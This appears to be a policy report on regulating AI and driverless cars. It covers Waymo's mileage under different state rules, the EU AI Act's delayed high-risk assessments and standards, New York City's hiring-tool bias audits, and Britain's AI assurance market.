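Supporters of light regulation can point to Phoenix, where Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, two years before it did so in San Francisco. Europe, which requires approval in advance, has no driverless fleet of comparable size. The American strategy of September 2026 also presents removing "unnecessary red tape" as a way to speed deployment.

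Within the United States, however, the pattern is different. Waymo's total driverless mileage by the end of June 2026 was as follows.

| Area | Millions of miles | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles | 149.5 | 55% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 34% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 3% |

More than half of the miles were in California, where permits are among the most demanding in the country. Texas had allowed driverless cars without a special permit since 2017, yet Waymo drove only about 0.6 million driverless miles in Austin in 2024, compared with 18.5 million in California. Light state rules may have helped driverless cars start early in Phoenix, but they were not enough to attract a large fleet to Texas, and a large fleet operated in California without them.

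Other explanations fit these figures better. Waymo's headquarters are near San Francisco, so its engineers could test nearby. San Francisco and Los Angeles have many people who already pay for rides. Waymo also notes that none of the cities in its data has much snow. The technology needs investors who can wait years for a profit. General Motors gave up after spending $10 billion, and few European companies have had that much to spend.

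China's experience is further evidence that driverless services can grow without light rules. Companies there need permission from local authorities, yet Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. Government support and strong domestic firms probably helped. Permission can also come quickly when a city government wants the cars, even under strict formal requirements.

But comparing states cannot rule out an effect of light federal rules, because those rules apply equally in California and Texas. A Waymo engineer can change the driving software without federal approval. In Europe, a significant change may require an authority to review the existing approval, which could matter a great deal for software that developers update every few weeks.

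François Guichard, a UN official who worked on the new global rules, says they will break a decade-long "deadlock" by giving manufacturers certainty and consumers more confidence (Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026)). Large fleets were carrying passengers in the United States and China before the rules existed, so a lack of global rules cannot have been the main obstacle there. It may have mattered more in countries that require approval but had no agreed way to grant it. European parts makers fear that heavy data-recording requirements could create new bottlenecks, according to CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

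Waymo's plan to operate in London may soon provide a better test, because it would put the same company and much the same technology under British rules. Researchers could record how long Waymo waits for permission, how often it must revise its evidence and how quickly it adds cars once it has a permit. If permission comes quickly and the fleet still grows slowly, the cause is more likely to be London's streets, costs or passengers than the regulators.

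## The EU AI Act: rules that arrived before the means to apply them

Unlike the UN's rules for driverless cars, which cover one kind of product, the European Union's AI Act covers AI in fields as different as recruitment, policing and medicine. It is modelled on EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its demanding rules for "high-risk" systems were due to apply two years later. But the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards, and member states were late in appointing authorities and assessors. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, some of them until August 2028.

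### Two routes to high-risk status

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as producing sexual images of real people without their consent, and places few duties on most others. It allows high-risk systems, but the company that develops one, or sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, for which certain EU laws already require a third-party assessment. The second applies if the system has a use that the Act lists as sensitive, in fields such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant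 risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that ranks job applicants would therefore be high-risk, while software that only puts their CVs into a common format probably would not.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data to train and test it, document how it works and ensure that it keeps logs. Users need to know its limits, people must be able to oversee it, and it has to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The maker also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the system's performance after sale. These requirements are mostly goals, like the conditions of a British nuclear licence. For example, the Act sets no maximum error rate for systems that rank applicants or find tumours.

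### Who checks three systems

| System | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it before sale | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Employment is on the list | The maker | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Cameras that identify faces in a crowd | Biometrics is on the list | A notified body, or the maker if it fully applies harmonised standards | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
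| Software that finds tumours on X-rays | Device law requires a notified body | The notified body that assesses the device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The maker of the hiring tool checks its own quality system and technical documents and declares that the tool complies. The maker does not need a notified body, even if no standards exist.

The maker of the face-recognition system may do the same only if it fully applies harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise a notified body checks the maker's quality system and documents, much as it would for a medical device. Different arrangements apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

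The maker of the X-ray tool goes through the usual device procedure, and its notified body adds the AI Act's requirements to the review. The company should therefore need only a single assessment to cover both laws.

Jacobs and colleagues object that the product route does not account for the extra risk that AI may bring. Adding AI to a product that does not need a third-party assessment usually does not make it high-risk. Most custom-made medical devices, for example, are exempt from such assessments even if they belong to a dangerous class, so the high-risk duties do not apply to AI inside them. The 2026 amendments did not close this gap.

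### What the standards do, and why they are late

A company can't work out from the Act alone how accurate a hiring tool must be. A harmonised standard could specify which errors to measure and what records to keep. Following the standard would also give the company the usual presumption of compliance, as the European Commission confirms in its request to the standards bodies. A company can show compliance in other ways, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its method is good enough.

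Without standards, every maker of a face-recognition system like the one in the table must hire a notified body, including makers that could otherwise have assessed their own systems. A delay in writing standards therefore creates more work for assessors, who are in short supply.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to deliver the standards by April 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline maintained by the European Parliament's research service. The two organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

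The reasons for the delay are less well documented than the dates. One likely cause is that drafting of the standards began before the law was finished. The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the final Act, and revised the request only in June 2025, two months before the second deadline. The subject was also unfamiliar, because product standards usually deal with physical dangers and the Act also protects fundamental rights. Drafters had to consider, for example, how a company should test whether a hiring tool treats men and women fairly. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) described its use of harmonised standards for the Act as a first.

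Reaching agreement takes time too. National standards bodies comment on each draft during a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote on the final text later. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC said they would skip the final vote for AI standards that did well in the enquiry and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to work with a first edition that has faults the drafters already know about.

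The shortcut makes it more important to know who writes the drafts. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry after a complainant objected that the committee's minutes were not public and that big technology companies dominated its work. The Commission had said in its January 2025 letter that CEN and CENELEC were private bodies, and that it did not interfere in how they worked and could only accept or reject their finished standards. That answer is not very reassuring, since those standards will largely determine what the law means in practice. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

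By October 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, gave companies a presumption of compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it sets out the quality management system an AI provider should have in any sector. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The standard covers a company's procedures, not the performance of a particular system, so the maker of the face-recognition system would still need a notified body even if it followed EN 18286 perfectly.

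The other standards are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and a draft on logging both went out for enquiry in May 2026. The catalogue entry for the logging draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, lists that stage as due in February 2025, 15 months earlier, and publication as due on 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes three months to approve the logging standard, as it did with EN 18286, companies will be able to rely on it from about September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

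### Late authorities and a warning from assessors

Each member state needs one authority to appoint notified bodies for AI and another, the market surveillance authority, to investigate systems already on sale. EU rules on both have applied since August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reported that countries were late in designating both authorities and assessors. The final law does not state how many were missing, so it is hard to tell how large the shortage was.

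Team-NB, the association of device assessors, had already warned in October 2025 that a shortage of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the Act and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). It feared that unclear rules would lead developers to submit incomplete applications, which take more rounds of review, and that the Act would force notified bodies to hire many more specialists. It said its members already certified AI devices under official supervision, and proposed using their existing appointments to avoid repeating the work.

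In a later statement, Team-NB warned that countries might not be able to start designating assessors, known as notified bodies, under the AI Act until early 2027. That would leave about 18 months to designate them and complete their assessments of medical AI. Most notified bodies say certifying a device already takes more than a year. A body designated at the end of 2027 would have only seven months before the deadline, although much of its review might overlap with work it does anyway. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" of the Act for medical devices.

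Team-NB represents businesses that would have to pay for a second designation, and it asked officials to consider compensating them for rising costs. But the forecast was reasonable, given how slowly its members had requalified under the new device law.

### What the EU changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states in its second recital that late standards and late national arrangements had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". This acknowledges that a law can be harder to comply with than planned because the means to apply it are missing, even if its requirements have not become stricter.

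The postponement was 16 months for systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as the hiring tool, and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards or other support became available, but legislators chose fixed dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but they cannot be sure the standards will be ready by then.

Systems already on the market are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without an assessment, though versions designed for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption means useful systems don't have to be withdrawn overnight, but it may also tempt companies to launch just before the deadline and then put off improvements. The FDA's change control plans address a similar problem.

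Team-NB got part of what it wanted. Notified bodies designated under device law and similar laws may assess AI in products covered by those laws without waiting for a new designation, if authorities have already checked certain points about their independence and competence. Where sector law allows it, they can also apply for both designations together. But they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to recital 18, their temporary power to assess AI lasts 18 months, so it would end on about the same date. If it ends then, a body still waiting for a decision might be unable to assess AI systems in the last six months before the duties apply.

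Each designation will also use codes to state what a body is competent to assess. To check the X-ray tool, a body will need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images. This should keep unqualified assessors away from complex systems, but it could leave some kinds of AI with very few assessors.

The European Union also made some assessments more thorough. Jacobs and colleagues had found that under the original Act, assessors of certain products could examine the AI system without auditing the company's quality system. The Commission proposed adding the audit but dropping a required review of the AI system's technical documents. Jacobs and colleagues warned that in some cases the assessor might then check only the company. The final text requires both the audit and the document review, which seems right but adds work to each assessment.

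The changes went further for products with their own safety laws. Machinery now falls under machinery law for most purposes, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into that law by August 2028. Medical devices stay directly under the AI Act. For them and similar products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties it can limit because existing law gives equal or better protection. Legislators also clarified that features used only for convenience or efficiency do not count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger someone.

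### Was postponement the right answer?

The official reason for the delay is legal certainty. A company might build a logging system in 2026 based on its own reading of the Act, only for a standard published in 2027 to recommend a different design. It would then have to defend its design or pay to build another. Banks would have faced similar decisions, and Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that they were glad of the extra time. The Commission estimated that its whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million. These figures are rough, since the Commission considered the amendments technical and so did not carry out a formal impact assessment.

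On the other hand, moving a deadline penalises companies that prepared for it. Suppose one maker of hiring tools spends €300,000 to comply by August 2026 and then €10,000 a month on monitoring. A rival that waits until December 2027 avoids €160,000 in monitoring costs over those 16 months. The first company may struggle to recover the money from employers who prefer a well-tested tool, because with most of the standards unfinished and no notified body to check the tool, it has no recognised way to prove that its work was better. This is the problem Akerlof described. Companies may also doubt the next deadline, as device makers seem to have done when the EU kept extending theirs.

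The delay also means that people affected by high-risk systems wait longer for the Act's protection. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, from the Future of Life Institute, that civil society groups have called on EU leaders to support full enforcement. Job applicants can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but those laws do not require the makers of hiring tools to test and document them as the Act does. Defenders of the delay can argue that duties protect few people without an authority to enforce them. That justifies waiting for the authorities, but it does not justify exempting tools launched before the deadline for as long as their design stays the same.

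A third view is that better timing would not help much, because the requirements are excessive. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU overregulates high-risk AI, and that the 2026 changes were more cosmetic than real and only bought time. Jacobs and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that the Act leaves dangerous gaps. If companies still find compliance too expensive once they have clear standards and enough assessors, the requirements themselves are probably the main cause, which would support Raposo's view.

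### Makers who assess themselves

Carnahan and Phelps recommend a maker's own declaration for low-harm products, but an unfair hiring tool could harm thousands of applicants, few of whom would ever find out why they were rejected. Jacobs and colleagues add that the maker's internal check happens only once, without the later surveillance that a notified body would carry out. They consider a single inspection inconclusive for AI that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict.

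The maker is also the first to decide whether its tool is high-risk. If it concludes that a listed tool is harmless, it must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this registration, but legislators kept a shorter version. That was sensible, because authorities can at least use the database to find exemptions to question.

Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess, and the Gujarat experiment gives this criticism some support. The 2026 amendments go a small way towards separating assessors from the companies they check. For certain systems under its direct supervision, the Commission itself must entrust the assessment to a notified body and can dismiss one that does poor work. The provider still pays the body directly, and the arrangement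 does not cover medical devices or other regulated products.

The Act's defenders can point to the official supervision of notified bodies. Sending every hiring tool to a notified body would also lengthen a queue whose length is not yet known. And a company that has passed an assessment can still be liable for a defective product, as Jacobs and colleagues point out. Self-assessment is harder to defend without working market surveillance, and countries were late in setting up authorities, including those that should catch false declarations. Jacobs and his co-authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vouches for assessors, so they may be inclined to favour outside checks, but their point about one-off inspections is still a good one.

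The Commission's AI Office will need more staff too, because the amendments put it in charge of many systems built on general-purpose models. The Commission estimated that the new tasks it proposed for the office would take the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission. Legislators wrote that the office should have adequate resources, but left the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

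### Adoption before the duties apply

No company has yet had to assess a system under the Act's high-risk rules, so European use of AI in 2025 and 2026 cannot show whether these assessments build trust or how much business they prevent. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans and a duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and these may affect trust and adoption.

For now, the high-risk rules can affect adoption only through people's expectations. A company might cancel a hiring tool because it fears the cost of compliance, or an employer might wait for tools that meet the new requirements. Surveys of European firms can detect such plans, but they record expectations about the rules rather than experience with them. Launch dates may be more informative. If makers release many hiring tools in the autumn of 2027 and very few the following spring, they probably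 expected the duties to be expensive. Researchers would then need to check whether total launches fell over several years or companies had only moved them earlier.

The different treatment of hiring tools and face recognition could eventually provide a better test. If the full set of standards arrives only after the duties begin, it will make the rules clearer for both groups, but only makers of face-recognition systems will gain the right to stop using notified bodies. If launches of face-recognition systems then rise more than launches of hiring tools, that would suggest that the cost of assessors, or the wait for them, had been holding face-recognition systems back. Researchers would also need to count how many organisations used the systems, and to allow for the bans and public opposition that particularly affect face recognition.

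## Private audits: New York City's hiring law and Britain's assurance market

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a hiring tool may assess its own system. New York City already requires an independent audit of some hiring tools every year, and employers must post the results on their websites. Britain has no such rule, and its government has tried to build a market in which companies buy assurance voluntarily. In both places, the auditors are private firms that the client chooses and pays.

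### How a bias audit works

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

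The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and of different races or ethnicities, and also combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the main measure is

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and a tool recommends 280 of them for interview. The numbers here are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
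|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.83 |
| White applicants | 650 | 190 | 29% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 350 | 90 | 26% | 0.88 |
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 250 | 70 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 150 | 30 | 20% | 0.67 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. The tool passes that test for women as a whole and for Black applicants as a whole, but fails it for Black women. The law's combined categories reveal this, which makes them one of its better features. But the result is uncertain because the group is small. With 150 Black women applying, the 95% confidence interval for their selection rate runs from about 14% to 26%, and a rate of 24% would have given a ratio of 0.8.

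Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant might still cite the figure in a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median and compares those shares as an impact ratio. This ratio can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if men take all of the top 20 places and an employer that interviews the top 20 meets no women.

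The audit also omits age and disability. It does not test whether the tool picks good employees, so software that chose people at random would usually do very well on the audit.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the documents the law requires. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%).

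These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have used software that the law does not cover. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside a CV can decide that it is exempt without telling anyone. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance".

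Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to conclude that the law does not apply to it, because publishing the result could bring a lawsuit, while not publishing risks only a modest fine if someone notices.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of the tools it covers until most companies considered their products exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

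### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls did not reach the right department.

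Better call handling would help, but complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of violation. An applicant who never receives a notice may not know that the employer used software. Shavell argues for safety rules over lawsuits partly because some victims do not sue, and a regulator that waits for complaints has the same problem.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Because both groups applied the same law, this difference is the clearest evidence of weak enforcement. The department acknowledged that it lacked technical expertise, and it had not asked the city's technology office for help. However, the 17 cases were only possible violations, and the vague definition would make some of them hard to prove.

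Narrow scope and weak enforcement made each other worse. More inspectors could not have penalised an employer that the rules did not cover, and a broader definition would have achieved little if the department went on finding one violation where others found 17. Inspection would be easier to improve, because the city could inspect more employers without changing the law, whereas widening its scope would mean rewriting the rules against opposition from employers and vendors.

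It is hard to tell whether the law changed how many employers use hiring software, because nobody counted the tools before the law took effect. Some employers may have kept their software and given recruiters more say in decisions, which would take them outside the law without reducing use. A public register of hiring tools, including those employers consider exempt, would make compliance and adoption easier to measure.

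### The size of the British market

The British government has mostly tried to increase the supply of auditors and the demand for them. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a 2024 report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy that year.

Most of these firms are not independent auditors. Only 84 specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the total. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are firms with other main businesses, and 33 are companies that use AI and do assurance in-house. The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 accepts that third-party assessors are a relatively small part of the market. Its foreword puts the number of firms at 524, but its main text attributes a figure of 161 to the same research without explaining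 the difference.

The forecasts vary even more. In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the original analysis, projects that the market will reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if the growth of the previous five years continues. That would be about 18% a year, which the consultancy thinks is possible even if many obstacles remain. In the roadmap, the government forecasts £18.8 billion for the same year if Britain removes barriers to widespread AI adoption. This would take growth of about 30% a year, and the government does not explain in the roadmap how it arrived at the figure.

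Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* separately estimates a possible gain of more than £18 billion by 2030. The similar amounts may be a coincidence, since this estimate is for a date five years earlier and the two may count different things.

None of these figures is evidence that assurance increases the use of AI. Frontier Economics' forecast extends a recent trend, and the roadmap's forecast depends on AI spreading for other reasons. If companies use more AI, they will probably buy more assurance, even if assurance didn't influence their decision to use AI.

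### Four obstacles

The roadmap names quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the main obstacles to a good market in third-party assurance.

Buyers cannot easily tell which assurance services are good. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but in September 2025 no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, issued them. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic measures. Akerlof's problem applies to assurance too, because a hospital that cannot judge an AI tool may be equally unable to judge the auditor.

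An AI auditor may need to understand machine learning, the law and the industry that uses the system. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found in its research for the roadmap that firms mostly trained auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

Even a skilled auditor needs information that the client may want to protect. The roadmap describes several levels of access, from documents alone to a model's full inner workings. A bias audit like New York's needs little more than applicants' demographic groups and the tool's results, but an auditor who wants to know why Black women score badly may need the training data. Some companies also never recorded the necessary information. One technical way to protect the client's information is a secure computing environment where an auditor can run tests without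 taking the model or the data away.

The last obstacle is that assessment methods have to keep up with AI, and investors have little reason to fund research that every auditor can use. A 2026 scoping review of audits of AI systems suggests that the methods are immature. More than 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals, and fewer than 5% of the studies cited a technical standard. Commercial auditors rarely publish their work, so practice may be somewhat ahead of the literature, but buyers cannot check whether it is.

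Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested a method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Assessors identify who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, interview those people, rate the work against good practice and write a report modelled on accountants' reports. The researchers tried the method on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed experts about it. The method seemed usable and found problems specific to each system. Two systems are too few to show that different assessors would reach the same conclusions, which a buyer comparing two reports would want to know.

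### Certify the person, the process or the firm?

The government considered three ways to improve quality. A professional body could certify or register individual auditors, as happens in law and medicine. An assessor could certify a particular process, such as a method of testing for bias. Or UKAS could accredit whole firms.

It chose to start with individuals because the standards needed for the other two options were still too few or too new. Certifying a process too early could also suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not. These are good reasons for caution, but even a well-qualified auditor can give a poor opinion if the client withholds data or if nobody has decided what result is acceptable.

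The roadmap explicitly excluded the certification of AI products. Britain could therefore have registered auditors working for accredited firms but no agreed mark that a hospital or an employer could use to check that a particular tool works.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already buy certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers a company's management system for AI, including its policies, the people responsible for them and how it finds and deals with risks. The company must assess how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct problems. The company also defines the scope, so a certificate may cover only one division or group of products.

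A certification body reviews the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

UKAS examines the procedures and auditor qualifications of the certification bodies it accredits, and its assessors observe some of their audits. It repeats these checks regularly and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including that their auditors understand AI. Accreditation is voluntary for this work, so unaccredited firms can also sell certificates. Buyers should therefore check who issued a certificate and what it covers, and UKAS's online service, CertCheck, can help.

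Suppose the company behind the hiring tool in the table holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, much as the breast implant maker PIP had a certified quality system. Its staff find the impact ratio of 0.67 for Black women, record it, assess the possible harm and plan to retrain the model next year. The company may well meet the standard, which sets no minimum impact ratio, even though Black women who apply this year still face the same tool.

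The certificate can still be useful. A company that tests its models and keeps records is more likely to find a fault, and its records make an outside audit cheaper. Customers should also ask for test results.

### When the client pays

An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid reporting bad results. New York's rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But the client can still pay the auditor a fee, and can hire someone else the following year. British firms that buy assurance voluntarily have even more freedom, as they can choose the auditor, limit the scope of the audit and decide not to publish the results.

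The 35 people in DSIT's focus groups cared as much about who did the checking as how it was done. They considered assurance untrustworthy if it came only from a profit-seeking developer. The groups were small, and it is unclear whether the participants would trust an outside auditor paid by the developer.

Auditors can be honest even when their clients pay them. A firm with a valuable reputation may refuse to risk it for one customer, and a professional body could expel a dishonest member. These protections work best if somebody eventually discovers a bad audit, and a subtle bias in a hiring tool may never be noticed. The Gujarat experiment suggests stronger remedies, including random assignment of auditors, payment from a central pool and rechecks of their work. New York could adopt these fairly easily because a law already requires the audits, but in a voluntary market a company that dislikes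 its assigned auditor can go without an audit.

### The consortium and the innovation fund

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop AI assurance as a profession. BCS, the professional institute for computing, leads the consortium, whose members include UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the first year's work should produce a code of ethics, a framework of skills, guidance on what information auditors need, and recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. The code will be voluntary, and there may be a public register of people who follow it.

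The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new methods of assessing highly capable systems. In January 2026 the government gave £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). According to the official procurement record (Find a Tender, 2026), the centre's tasks include researching how to evaluate AI systems and helping companies test new assurance products.

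ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If all of the centre's money comes from there, only about £0.5 million remains for other projects. Under the roadmap, the first round of applications was due to open in spring 2026, but techUK's *One year on* (2026), which announced a conference for that September, still referred to what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". A measurement centre may well be a good use of the money, because auditors' results can't be compared without common tests, but it differs from a competition open to many small firms.

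### A new prime minister

The government that wrote the roadmap left office on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. He abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. Responsibility for AI strategy, AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, according to *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The fact sheet does not mention AI assurance, so it is unclear who is now in charge of the roadmap.

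The policy seems to have survived so far. Penketh notes in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the consortium in June, is still responsible for AI and now attends cabinet. In September techUK reported that the consortium was working on its code, skills framework and information guidance. But techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so it has reason to present the programme as healthy. It also still named DSIT as the consortium's supporter two months after the government had announced the end of the department.

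The government may come to rely less on voluntary measures. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed inspectors to enforce them. At first, only four inspectors covered thousands of mills. New York's experience with Local Law 144 supports his point about enforcement. But his speech was mainly about safety and security, and it is not yet clear whether he intends to require audits of ordinary products such as hiring tools.

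### Can buyers define good assurance?

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed people in the field for *Going Pro?*, its study of whether AI assurance should become a profession. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the institute argues that companies may adopt assurance voluntarily to protect their reputations, win customers and reassure investors. A recognised profession could strengthen those incentives. The institute also favours frameworks that can change as evidence accumulates, and a professional body can revise its rules more easily than a legislature can.

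techUK says that investors already ask for assurance evidence, that insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and that procurement teams are starting to put AI governance in contracts. It gives no figures for any of this, but the mechanism is plausible. An insurer that pays for an AI system's mistakes has a good reason to learn which audits predict them. Large buyers can also set requirements themselves. DSIT planned to build a self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, into government purchasing, which could give many suppliers a common baseline without a new law.

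Frontier Economics' analysis gives reasons for doubt by identifying four market failures: unequal information, benefits to people who do not pay, uncertainty about the AI market and poor coordination. The second matters most for hiring tools because applicants benefit from a fair tool but the employer pays for the audit. If the tool finds good staff cheaply, the employer may see little reason to pay for a thorough check of how it treats other applicants. Coordination is also difficult because an auditor gains little from adopting a common method until its competitors and customers do the same.

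Some of the demand for voluntary assurance also comes from laws abroad. DSIT cites a study by British regulators which suggests that more British buyers were considering the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law when they chose assurance services. Uncertainty about future British rules seems to reduce demand. Existing regulations are also unclear, which is part of the reason that only 44% of the 1,347 business leaders in DSIT's survey said they were comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with them.

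The assurance market can probably work without a regulator where the buyer is the one harmed when a system fails. A factory that buys software to predict breakdowns will soon find out if it is bad, and an insurer can compare audits with claims. Where the harm falls on job applicants, patients or others who did not choose the system, somebody has to set a minimum standard for them. Local Law 144 tried to do this but set no pass mark, so a legal requirement does not guarantee a useful definition of good assurance.

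### Regulators with little to spend

In Britain, setting such minimums would fall largely to existing regulators, each of which applies its own laws to AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the legal position "patchy and confused" and objects that no single body coordinates the many regulators. As a result, people harmed by AI may have nowhere to seek redress.

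These regulators differ greatly in their resources. In 2024 Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported that it had about 60 AI experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law and so has a direct interest in hiring tools, said that year that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016, a large cut after inflation. The Commission would struggle to investigate the software of many employers even if it had clear powers to do so.

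Extra funding for regulators has been modest. The government announced £10 million in February 2024 to help them develop AI skills and tools, an amount a parliamentary committee called clearly insufficient. MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reports another £2.7 million in September 2025, about a quarter of what the Centre for AI Measurement later received. The centre's tests could help regulators as well as private auditors, but regulators still need staff who can use the tests and recognise when a company has submitted a weak audit.

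## Frontier AI developers: from voluntary testing to required audits

Regulators that lack the resources to examine many hiring tools would find it even harder to examine the general-purpose models on which companies increasingly build those tools. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, have mostly decided for themselves which outsiders may test their models and what those outsiders may see. In autumn 2026, two leading developers agreed to let assessors work inside their companies. A law that Illinois passed that summer goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

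### The model, the company or both

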